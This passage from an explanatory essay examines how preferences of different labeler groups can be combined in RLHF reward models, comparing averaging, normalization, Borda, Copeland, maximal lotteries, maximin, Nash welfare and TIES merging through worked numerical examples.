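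Harsanyi's theorem assumes preferences over lotteries. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use it to justify aiming for the population's average utility, but acknowledge that their utilities describe definite outcomes. The same is true of ordinary reward models, because labelers compare finished replies, not gambles. The theorem also starts from the preferences of individual people, and a group whose members disagree may have no single coherent ranking. Harsanyi's argument is therefore a reason to add up utilities if a developer can measure them, but it does not show that Bradley–Terry rewards are the right numbers to add.

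### What the size of a reward measures

Comparisons fix only the differences between a group's rewards, so its model could add 10 to every answer's reward. That would not change how the average ranks the answers, but changing the scale of the rewards could. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's preferences stay the same. They favor aggregation rules that such rescaling cannot affect.

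In a Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the reward depends on how consistently people choose. A group's reward can be written as r = c × u, where u is its utility and c measures how closely its choices follow that utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that c is the same for all users and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, enough comparisons from people with identical utilities would reveal those utilities up to a constant, and a developer could meaningfully average the groups' utilities. If c varies, comparisons cannot separate it from u.

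Suppose two groups have equally strong and opposite preferences about a pair of answers, with a utility difference of 1 each way. One group's labelers work carefully (c = 2) and the other's are rushed (c = 1). The careful labelers choose their preferred answer 88% of the time and the rushed ones 73%. The fitted rewards for the two answers therefore differ by 2 in the careful group's model and by 1 in the rushed group's, and merging the models with equal coefficients favors the careful group's answer.

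How consistently people answer may also be related to their views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who answered less consistently tended to rate content as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. If the same were true of groups, more lenient groups would tend to have smaller reward scales, and an average would give more weight to stricter groups for a reason unrelated to how much either side cares.

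*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which the consistency of a preference does not reflect its importance. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both comparisons split close to 100 to 0, so a Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same reward.

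To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which reply won. Labelers reported that the question added about 6–10% to the time per item, which seems a small increase for information that ordinary comparisons don't contain. But the amounts can't be compared directly between people, because the same sum means less to someone rich. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in how much labelers care as well as differences in wealth. They were also modeling a single developer's preferences and weren't trying to weigh groups against one another.

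Aouad and colleagues show that training on pooled data discounts people with strong preferences, which is still a good argument for averaging the rewards of separate models instead. Suppose an answer has a utility of 1 for 70% of people and −4 for the other 30%, compared with a default answer at 0. The mean utility is −0.5, so the default is better on average. But people of the first type choose the answer over the default 73% of the time and people of the second type 2% of the time, or 52% overall, so pooled training ranks the answer above the default. Separate models would recover the values 1 and −4, and merge coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the correct mean. This requires that the developer can identify the types, that c is the same for both, and that people within each type agree.

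### Six groups and two answers

Members of real groups disagree, so a group's reward scale reflects how united the group is. If 60% of a group always choose answer B and 40% always choose answer A, the best-fitting reward difference between B and A is the log-odds, ln(60/40) = 0.405, however strongly the members feel. With a 90–10 split, it is 2.20. A divided group therefore counts for less in the average than a united one, even if both have the same merge coefficient.

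Take six groups of equal size with equal merge coefficients. Five of them favor answer B by 60% to 40%, and one favors answer A by 90% to 10%. Adding up the differences gives:

For B: 5 × ln(60/40) = 5 × 0.405 = 2.03

For A: ln(90/10) = 2.20

A scores higher than B under the average, although five of the six groups and 51.7% of all people favor B. The sixth group outweighs the other five combined once more than about 88% of its members favor A.

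After dividing by six, A leads by only 0.03, so a policy trained at β = 5 would give A only slightly more often than B. The lead grows quickly as the sixth group nears unanimity, because log-odds are steep there. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to a group's reward difference, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. If the sixth group favored A by 99% to 1%, 50.2% of people would still prefer B, but a policy trained at the same β would give A about eight times as often as B.

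Whether the average is wrong to favor A depends on why the five groups split 60–40. If each of their members slightly prefers B and picks it 60% of the time, while every member of the sixth group strongly prefers A, the average weighs intensity as a utilitarian would want. But suppose 60% of the five groups' members firmly want B, 40% firmly want A, and everyone in all six groups cares equally. Then B has the larger total utility because more people want it, and the average is wrong by the same utilitarian standard.

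If each labeler makes only one choice, both situations produce the same data. A developer could distinguish them by asking the same people to compare the same or similar replies repeatedly, since firm supporters would keep giving the same answer. Without such data, I would not treat A's higher average score as evidence that the sixth group cares more.

### Rescaling the groups' rewards

A developer can put the groups on a common scale before averaging. One method shifts and rescales each group's rewards so that its worst answer scores 0 and its best scores 1. Economists call the sum of utilities normalized this way relative utilitarianism (*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, 2020). Another method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which gives every group the same variance. In the linear case, neither method needs new training, because dividing a group's rewards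 by a number has the same effect on the ranking as dividing its merge coefficient by that number.

The case for rescaling is that no group should gain influence merely because its reward values are larger. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that normalization stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. Philosophers face the same problem when a person is unsure which of several moral theories is true and the theories have no common unit of value. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020) that scaling to equal variance is the most plausible way to give each theory, or each person, equal influence.

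Both methods make the result depend on which answers the developer includes. With only A and B, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size for every group, so the six-group example becomes a vote among groups, which B wins five to one. The developer could then add an insulting reply, C, that every group ranks last. The five groups that prefer B place C 2 points below A, and the sixth group, which finds B nearly as bad as C, places C 0.1 below B.

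| Scale and answers included | B's lead, summed over five groups | A's lead in the sixth group | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2.03 | 2.20 | A |
| Equal range, A and B | 5.00 | 1.00 | B |
| Equal variance, A and B | 10.00 | 2.00 | B |
| Equal range, A, B and C | 0.84 | 0.96 | A |
| Equal variance, A, B and C | 1.93 | 2.07 | A |

Nobody wants C, yet including it changes the winner from B to A. Kenneth Arrow noticed this weakness of range normalization in 1951, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who gave relative utilitarianism an influential set of axioms in 1999, assumed a set of options broad enough to contain each person's best and worst. A developer could imitate this with a large, fixed collection of answers, so that adding one more insult would hardly matter, but someone would still have to choose the collection.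 *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds that Dhillon and Mertens's result does not cover cases where some individuals have identical or exactly opposite preferences, as labeler groups easily can.

Rescaling also erases real differences in intensity. Suppose one group finds some replies to bereaved people deeply hurtful, while another has only a faint preference about style. Rescaling their rewards to the same range gives both groups the same influence. Alamdari and colleagues leave out anyone who is completely indifferent, since there is no range to divide by, but someone who is almost indifferent gets full weight. If a group's small reward differences are mostly label noise, rescaling amplifies that noise.

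A common scale also does not give groups influence in proportion to their size. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues with a majority and a minority whose weight vectors have equal length. Each group's merge coefficient is its share of the population. In this model, a 30% minority prevails in a smaller share of disputes as disagreement grows. It prevails in about 26% of them when the groups disagree on half of all pairs, about 12.5% when they disagree on five pairs out of six, and none when they disagree on everything.

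Feffer and colleagues also considered groups that misreport their preferences to move the average. The majority can offset whatever the minority reports, and whenever the resulting game has a stable outcome in which neither group randomizes its reports, the majority wins every dispute. The model is deliberately simple and assumes no disagreement within either group, but it shows that equal scales alone do not protect a minority.

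### Classical requirements and Arrow's theorem

Reward averaging satisfies some basic requirements of social choice theory, the study of aggregation rules. It respects unanimity, meaning that if every group's model scores A above B and all merge coefficients are positive, the average does too. A merged network can violate this when averaging parameters gives different results from averaging rewards. Reward averaging also treats groups with equal coefficients alike, so swapping their rewards doesn't change the result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) lists this symmetry among its axioms for combining rewards, along with continuity, which rules out abrupt changes in the collective decision after small changes in individual preferences. The averaged scores are also continuous, but a strongly optimized policy can still switch answers when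 a small change in scores reverses which answer ranks higher.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, which might seem to rule out a method with such desirable properties, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can handle every combination of rankings, respect unanimity, avoid giving one person the power to decide every comparison, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence means that the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

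The theorem does not apply to reward averaging because averaging uses scores instead of rankings. If the sixth group's support for A fell from 90% to 80%, every group would still rank the two answers as before, but A's lead in that group would shrink from 2.20 to 1.39 and the average would switch to favoring B. A rule that satisfies independence and uses only rankings would give the same result before and after this change.

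Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each person's utilities are numerical, if they cannot be compared between people. A rule that must give the same result however each person's numbers are rescaled cannot use the size of those numbers to settle a conflict. Averaging the original rewards escapes the theorem only by assuming that a point of reward means the same in every group. Relative utilitarianism avoids that assumption but gives up independence, which is why answer C could change the winner. For Bradley–Terry rewards, assuming a common unit is hard to defend whenever some groups are more divided, or label less consistently, than others.

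## Explicit aggregation rules on the same example

Economists and voting theorists have proposed many alternatives to the average, and each avoids some of its weaknesses but has others. A small example shows how much these alternatives can differ. Three labeler groups of equal size score three replies to a bereaved user. Reply A is secular, reply B is a brief condolence that everyone finds acceptable but nobody loves, and reply C is religious. Groups 1 and 2 score A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, while group 3 scores them as 0, 1 and 6.

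| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Group 2's reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Group 3's reward | 0 | 1 | 6 | |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Mean after dividing group 3's rewards by three | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | A |
| Head-to-head majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Lowest reward in any group | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

The mean of n groups' rewards is (1/n) × Σ rᵢ(answer), and C has the highest mean because group 3 cares so much about it. If group 3's rewards are three times too large, perhaps because its labelers choose more consistently, A has the highest mean after correction. A also beats both B and C by two to one in head-to-head votes with one vote per group. A has the highest median reward too, and the median is a common defense against exaggeration. A developer who considers only the worst-off group would choose B, since A and C each leave some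 group with 0.

All three replies therefore win under some reasonable rule, even with perfectly accurate reward models and no merging error.

### Pooled training and the Borda count

Pooled training sees only choices between pairs of answers, and it ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate:

Borda(x) = the average, over the other answers y, of P(x preferred to y).

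*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for labelers whose differences are hidden from the reward model. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own reward.

The proof relies on the fact that once training has minimized the loss, no small change in the reward of x can lower it further. This requires the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over the opponents y to equal the average of P(x preferred to y), so the model's predicted win rate for each answer equals its actual win rate. Since the predicted win rate against a given field of answers rises with an answer's reward, the answer that wins more often must have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

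In the example, labelers in groups 1 and 2 choose A over B 73% of the time, and those in group 3 do so 27% of the time. Overall, labelers choose A over B 58% of the time and A over C 59% of the time. A's Borda score is 0.58, and B and C both score about 0.46. Pooled training therefore ranks A first, while averaging the three groups' separate models ranks C first. The developer's choice of method changes the resulting chatbot even when the labelers and their preferences stay the same.

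The reason, as Aouad and colleagues explained, is that pooled training discounts strong preferences. Group 3 prefers C to A by 6 points, three times the margin by which the other groups prefer A to C. But its labelers choose C 99.8% of the time, not much more often than the others choose A (88%).

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

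The ethical case for Borda is that it rewards broad acceptability. An answer scores well if most people prefer it to most alternatives, even if few rank it first. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic objection that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones. Suppose three of five groups rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Most groups put A first, but B has a Borda score of 0.7 and A has 0.6, because every group prefers B to C. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, A wins.

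Borda scores also depend on how many versions of each answer the labelers see. In the three-group example, C scores slightly higher than B (0.461 against 0.456). Adding one paraphrase of A to the comparisons puts B ahead, because labelers prefer A to C slightly more often than they prefer A to B. This could easily happen in practice, since language models produce many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but it requires choosing a measure of closeness. Reward averaging doesn't have this problem at the aggregation step, because each group's model scores an answer independently of the other answers.

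### Majority labels and maximal lotteries

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on such labels replaces Borda with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. With one vote per group, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0.

Copeland's rule needs no common unit of reward, and an answer that beats every other answer always comes first. But the rule ignores how strongly each group prefers an answer, so Group 3 would still lose if it gave C a reward of 600. It also ignores the size of a majority, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote.

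A developer can also aim for Copeland's rule while keeping the individual labels. An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that researchers have built smooth training losses that approximate the rule. But they warn that networks trained to imitate a voting rule can match its winners on most inputs and still violate the principles that define it, because the violations occur in situations that are rare in the training data.

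Majority votes can also form a cycle. If one group ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each reply has a Copeland score of 1, so all three tie under Copeland's rule.

Maximal lotteries handle such cycles by choosing probabilities instead of a single answer. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over answers such that, for any other distribution q,

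the average of M(x, y), with x drawn from p and y drawn from q, is at least 0.

No other way of choosing replies, random or not, would beat this rule in a majority vote on average. In the cycle, it chooses each reply one third of the time. In the original example, where A beats every other reply, it always chooses A.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains a policy against competing policies until none of them produces answers that people prefer to the trained policy's more than half the time. It uses no reward model, so there are none to merge.

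The case for maximal lotteries is that they use only comparisons, follow clear majorities and randomize only when the majorities conflict. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect them, although adding near-copies can. But they protect minorities very little. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the lottery always picks A, whatever the other 49% prefer. And when the lottery randomizes, two people who ask the same question may get opposite kinds of reply.

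### How much welfare comparisons can lose

If a point of reward means the same in every group, C is the best reply on average, with a mean reward of 2. Pooled training, Copeland and maximal lotteries all choose A, whose mean is 1.33, so the best possible mean is 1.5 times the mean these rules achieve. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations.

Gölz and colleagues calculated distortion for utilities between 0 and 1 and labelers who all choose with the same consistency c. If each labeler makes only one comparison, then for any rule there are populations on which its distortion is at least

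(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

This is about 1.08 for c = 1 and about 3.0 for c = 6. The example corresponds to c = 6 once its rewards are divided by 6 to fit the range. More consistent labelers make the worst case worse, because their choices look nearly the same for moderate preferences as for strong ones.

| | Distortion, no limit on how far the policy moves | Distortion, policy kept near its starting point |
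|---|---|---|
| Borda (pooled training) | At least about c, at most proportional to c² | Exponential in c or worse |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | About c/2 | About c/2 |
| Best possible for any rule | About c/2 | About c/2 |

The bounds in the table are for large c. In the worst case, no rule does better than maximal lotteries, and pooled training is at least twice as bad. The right-hand column is closer to practice, since developers normally keep the policy near its starting point. In that setting, the distortion of pooled training can be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, however, and the loss may be much smaller on a typical set of prompts.

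Averaging the groups' separate reward models finds C and avoids this loss, as long as each group is united and its model is accurate.

Distortion can also be low for the whole population but high for a particular group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy answer differently depending on a user's groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Much of this gain depends on being able to give different people different coffees.

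### How pooled training can overrule everyone

Like Borda, pooled training respects unanimity when each answer can have its own reward. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so a limited set of parameters determines all the rewards together. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that, under this constraint, a pooled linear reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every labeler. The result covers Bradley–Terry training and a wide range of similar losses.

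In a variant of their construction that fits the running example, A has the features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). Groups 1 and 2 both use the weights (1, 3) and group 3 uses (−1, 0), which produces the same rankings as in the first table. A fourth reply, D, is almost identical to C, with features (−0.02, 0.01). Groups 1 and 2 give D a reward of 0.01 and group 3 gives it 0.02, so all three groups prefer D to C, which gets 0.

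If labelers always choose according to these rankings and every pair gets equally many comparisons, Bradley–Terry training on the pooled data produces weights of about 0.32 and 0.22. D's reward is then −0.02 × 0.32 + 0.01 × 0.22, or about −0.004. The pooled model ranks D below C, even though all three groups prefer D to C.

This happens because the model uses the same two weights for every comparison. The comparisons involving A and B have large differences in features, so they mostly determine the weights. C and D are so similar that the model predicts a split close to 50–50 whichever way it ranks them, so getting their order wrong barely increases the loss. Disagreement about the other pairs keeps the weights small, so training can't enlarge them until the model ranks every unanimous pair correctly.

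Averaging the three groups' weights gives 0.33 and 2, which makes D's reward positive. It must be positive because, with fixed features, averaging parameters is the same as averaging rewards and respects unanimity. On this point, averaging the models is clearly better than pooling the data.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found the same failure for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also proved that, under some further assumptions, linear models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and have equal length. This suggests developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to label. Even with such data, the model can still go against a consistent set of majority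 preferences.

Another option is to impose unanimity directly. Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear model could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) allow each answer a small correction to its linear reward and penalize violations during training. On a dataset of real preferences, their linear model violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry. They also note an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it doesn't change the theorem.

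This doesn't show that serious violations are common. The violation above involves two nearly identical replies, and large groups of labelers rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the theorem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, an answer that is worse on every principle could still get a higher reward.

### Rules that protect the worst-off

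Maximin chooses the answer whose lowest reward across the groups, min rᵢ(answer), is highest. The philosopher John Rawls argued for judging social arrangements by the position of their worst-off members, and maximin applies that idea to rewards. In the example, maximin selects B.

Maximin training applies the rule to the policy's average reward for each group, and this changes the result. A policy that gives A 75% of the time and C 25% of the time has an average reward of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 for groups 1 and 2, and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 for group 3. Every group does better than with B, which gives each group 1. Alternating between a secular and a religious reply can therefore give every group a higher average reward than a compromise, although each user still gets one or the other.

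The main objection to maximin is that it gives the worst-off group a veto. If we add a fourth group that dislikes all three replies and scores them −1.2, −1.1 and −1.0, maximin selects C, the reply that groups 1 and 2 like least, because of a 0.1 difference in the scores of a group that hardly cares which reply is chosen.

With Bradley–Terry rewards, it isn't clear which group is worst off. Adding 2 to all of group 3's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but the lowest rewards for A, B and C in the original example become 2, 1 and 0, so maximin selects A. Such shifts don't affect which option has the highest mean reward. If the developer instead divides group 3's rewards by three, a policy trained by maximin gives C half the time instead of a quarter, because maximin favors groups that look badly off. Rescaling has the opposite effect under the mean.

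Nash welfare lies between the mean and maximin. It scores an answer by the product of the groups' utilities, r₁ × r₂ × r₃. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2, but for two people the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so the equal outcome scores higher under Nash welfare.

A major advantage of Nash welfare is that rescaling a group's rewards doesn't change the ranking. Dividing group 3's rewards by three, for instance, divides every product by three. If the policy may randomize, Nash welfare in the example gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, matching the shares of the population that favor them. A minority gets a share in proportion to its size, which neither the mean nor majority rule guarantees.

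But the product needs a meaningful zero, and Bradley–Terry rewards don't have one:

| Added to every reward | A | B | C | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 10 | 1,440 | 1,331 | 1,600 | C |

A developer could define zero as the value of a fallback reply, such as a refusal to answer, but that choice would influence every result. A group whose utility is close to zero also almost has a veto.

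A developer who can't decide between the mean and the minimum can use a formula that contains both. For n groups, the log-sum-exp rule is

(1/α) × log( (1/n) × Σ exp(α × rᵢ) ).

As α approaches 0, the formula approaches the mean. It approaches the minimum when α is very negative and the maximum when α is very large. In the example, C wins for any α above about −0.24, A wins between −0.69 and −0.24, and B wins below −0.69. The formula is attractive because α makes explicit how much the developer cares about the worst-off. But the preference data don't determine α, and its meaning depends on the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying α by ten.

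The choice of rule may matter little if the candidate answers are already good compromises. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write statements that small groups of people in Britain could agree on, about questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A reward model predicted each person's agreement with 16 candidate statements, and a welfare rule selected one. The researchers found no reliable difference between the mean, Nash welfare and maximin in people's average or lowest agreement, probably because every candidate was written to win broad agreement, so the statement with the best average was rarely terrible for anyone. This finding may not apply to replies A and C, which are a much harder case.

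### Comparing the rules across countries

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested several of these rules in training, using Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, and 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Each country was one group, with its own small model that predicted how its people would answer.

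The language model had to predict a typical group's answers, as either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options. Each country's model scored the prediction by how well it matched that country. A server then combined the scores using their minimum, maximum or mean, or an adaptive rule, and used the result to train the language model. The adaptive rule takes the mean when the countries' scores are similar. Otherwise, it uses a version of log-sum-exp that gives more weight to countries with low scores in earlier rounds.

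Srewa and colleagues measured fairness with an index that compares the scores of different countries on the same question. It is the average over questions of

1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²).

Equal scores give an index of 1. The results for the ranking task, with a reward that gives most credit for getting the top positions right, were:

| Rule used in training | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
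|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best fairness index and the best average, but the plain mean scored slightly higher for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country, while its results table lists 0.61 as the average and 0.45 as the minimum. Training on the minimum score did not raise it either. The differences are small and the table gives no margins of error, so these results are weak evidence that any of the four rules is better than the others.

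A more basic weakness of the index is that it rewards equal scores even if they are equally bad. In the three-group example, B has a perfect index of 1, A has 0.67 and C has 0.33. A useless reply worth 0.1 to every group would also get 1. In the experiment, the language model already had an index of 0.98 on one measure of the probability task before training on the countries' rewards, although its predictions were about twice as far from the countries' answers as they were after training.

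Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. A single set of probabilities can be fairly close to many countries' answers, whereas a reply to a bereaved user has to be religious or not. The server also combined scores rather than parameters, so the experiment compares explicit rules with reward averaging and does not test parameter averaging.

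### TIES merging as a vote over parameters

Some merging methods include something like a vote. One is TIES, which preserved refusals better than plain averaging in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiment. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (Chaichana, Trachu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each model's update to zero, usually keeping the largest 20%. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total as the winning sign. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with that sign.

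The vote is weighted by the size of each group's parameter change. If training raised a parameter by 0.5 for each of two groups and lowered it by 1.2 for a third, the changes sum to −0.2. The negative sign therefore wins, and the merged model gets the full −1.2, even though two of the three groups raised the parameter. A group whose training changed the parameters more, perhaps because it had more data or trained for longer, has more influence on the vote.

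A parameter also doesn't represent an opinion about answers. In the earlier example with reward a·w·x, the settings a = 1, w = 2 and a = −1, w = −2 express the same preferences but would count as opposite votes on both parameters. Chaichana and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rearrange a network's features, so that parameters in the same position no longer have the same function in two models, and that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Their method converts the updates to a shared set of directions before voting. In a test that merged image classifiers for eight tasks, accuracy was 66.1% with plain averaging, 72.5% with TIES and 77.5% with their method. But for one language model, TIES did worse than plain averaging (48.7% against 57.6%). All of these tasks had correct answers, so the results don't show how TIES treats groups that disagree.

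Even when every parameter has the same clear meaning in every model, voting on parameters can reverse a preference that all groups share. Suppose three groups have linear reward models with two features, trained from weights of zero. The models for groups 1 and 2 each end up with weights of 1 and 0, and the model for group 3 with weights of 3 and −2. Reply X has one more unit of each feature than reply Y, so every group's model scores X exactly 1 point higher. TIES averages the first feature's weights to 1.67 because their signs all agree. Only group 3 has a nonzero weight for the second feature, so the merged weight is −2. The merged model therefore scores X 0.33 points lower than Y, although all three groups prefer X. Plain averaging gives weights of 1.67 and −0.67, which keeps X 1 point ahead.

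## Equal say for groups or for persons

Each labeler group had one vote in the majority votes of the bereavement example, which assumes that groups should have equal say. That assumption is easy to defend when the groups are equally large, as they were in that example. Groups usually differ in size, so a developer who sets the merge coefficients has to choose whether to give equal weight to groups, people or comparisons.

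In a hypothetical pool of 100 labelers, 60 belong to group X and 40 to group Y. Each member of X has labeled 20 comparisons and each member of Y has labeled 50, so X has supplied 1,200 labels and Y 2,000.

| What gets equal weight | X's merge coefficient | Y's merge coefficient | Weight of a member of Y, relative to a member of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| People | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
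| Comparisons | 0.375 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The best argument for equal group weights is that they protect minorities. If X and Y keep disagreeing about the same subjects and care equally about them, X wins every time if every person counts equally. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* adds that such losses accumulate, since a user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. However, equal group weights make each member of Y count for more than each member of X.

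Weighting people equally follows the principle of one person, one vote. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, but he gave a separate argument for making them equal, recounted in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). He imagined a risk-neutral person who has an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people affected. In the example, this person has a 60% chance of being in X and would choose coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who was afraid of ending up in Y might choose different coefficients.

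Weighting groups by their number of comparisons minimizes statistical error if both groups are judging the same thing with the same amount of noise, such as whether a medical answer is correct. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes a related result, the Condorcet jury theorem. If each labeler is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But both results assume that there is a correct answer. On religious comfort, weighting by comparisons just gives more say to whoever labeled more, perhaps because they had more free time.

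Equal say may be the wrong aim. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract that draws on John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a fair procedure respects claims in proportion to their strength. For example, people who have recently lost someone arguably have a stronger claim than others to a say in how a chatbot answers the bereaved.

### Redrawing the groups

Suppose X's reward model scores the religious reply 1.0 higher than the secular one, and Y's scores the secular reply 1.2 higher. With equal coefficients, and assuming that parameter averaging matches reward averaging, the merged model scores the secular reply 0.1 higher. The developer then splits X into two groups of 30, say by age, and both have the same preferences as X. Each of the three groups now gets a third of the weight, so X's members hold two thirds instead of half, and the merged model scores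 the religious reply 0.27 higher.

Before the split, a policy trained at β = 5 gives the secular reply 1.6 times as often as the religious one, if the two replies start out equally likely. After the split, it gives the religious reply 3.8 times as often as the secular one, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the developer had split Y instead, Y's members would hold two thirds of the weight. Equal group weights therefore let whoever defines the groups determine the outcome, even unintentionally. A sign-up form with five boxes for Christian denominations and one for "no religion" would have this effect.

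The obvious reply is to weight groups by population. Each half of X then gets 0.3, and X's total stays at 0.6 however often the developer divides it. That solves the problem when the new groups agree with each other, but not when they differ:

| Group | Members who prefer the religious reply | Reward difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, undivided | 42 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
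| X, first half | 27 of 30 | 2.20 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| X, second half | 15 of 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Y | 8 of 40 | −1.39 | 0.4 | −0.55 |

With X undivided, the total is −0.05 and the secular reply scores higher. With X divided, the total is 0.10 and the religious reply scores higher. Each reply is preferred by 50 of the 100 people, so the boundary alone breaks the tie. As in the six-group example, a united group counts for more than a divided one. Population weights therefore reduce the influence of whoever draws the boundaries but don't eliminate it, and they also remove the extra protection for Y.

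They also require someone to choose the population, which could be the labelers, the chatbot's users or everyone in a country. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalize from the labelers to a much broader population of users, and the two can have very different proportions of X and Y.

Another reply is to have an algorithm group labelers who make similar choices, whatever their age or religion. This makes each group more united, and if groups are weighted by population, splitting a group whose members all agree changes nothing. The combination of preference-based groups and population weights seems the hardest to manipulate. But someone still has to decide how many groups to look for, and with equal group weights, a cluster of five people with unusual tastes would count as much as a cluster of 95.

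People also belong to several groups at once. A retired Black conservative woman is grouped with different people depending on whether the developer divides labelers by age, ethnicity, politics or gender. Making a separate group for each combination of categories accounts for this but produces tiny groups. Two genders, five ethnicities and four marital statuses make 40 groups, and 300 labelers spread evenly over them would leave seven or eight people in each, too few to train a reliable reward model. If the groups overlap instead, someone who belongs to four of them counts four times, unless the developer divides each person's weight among their groups.

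### How much demographic groups agree

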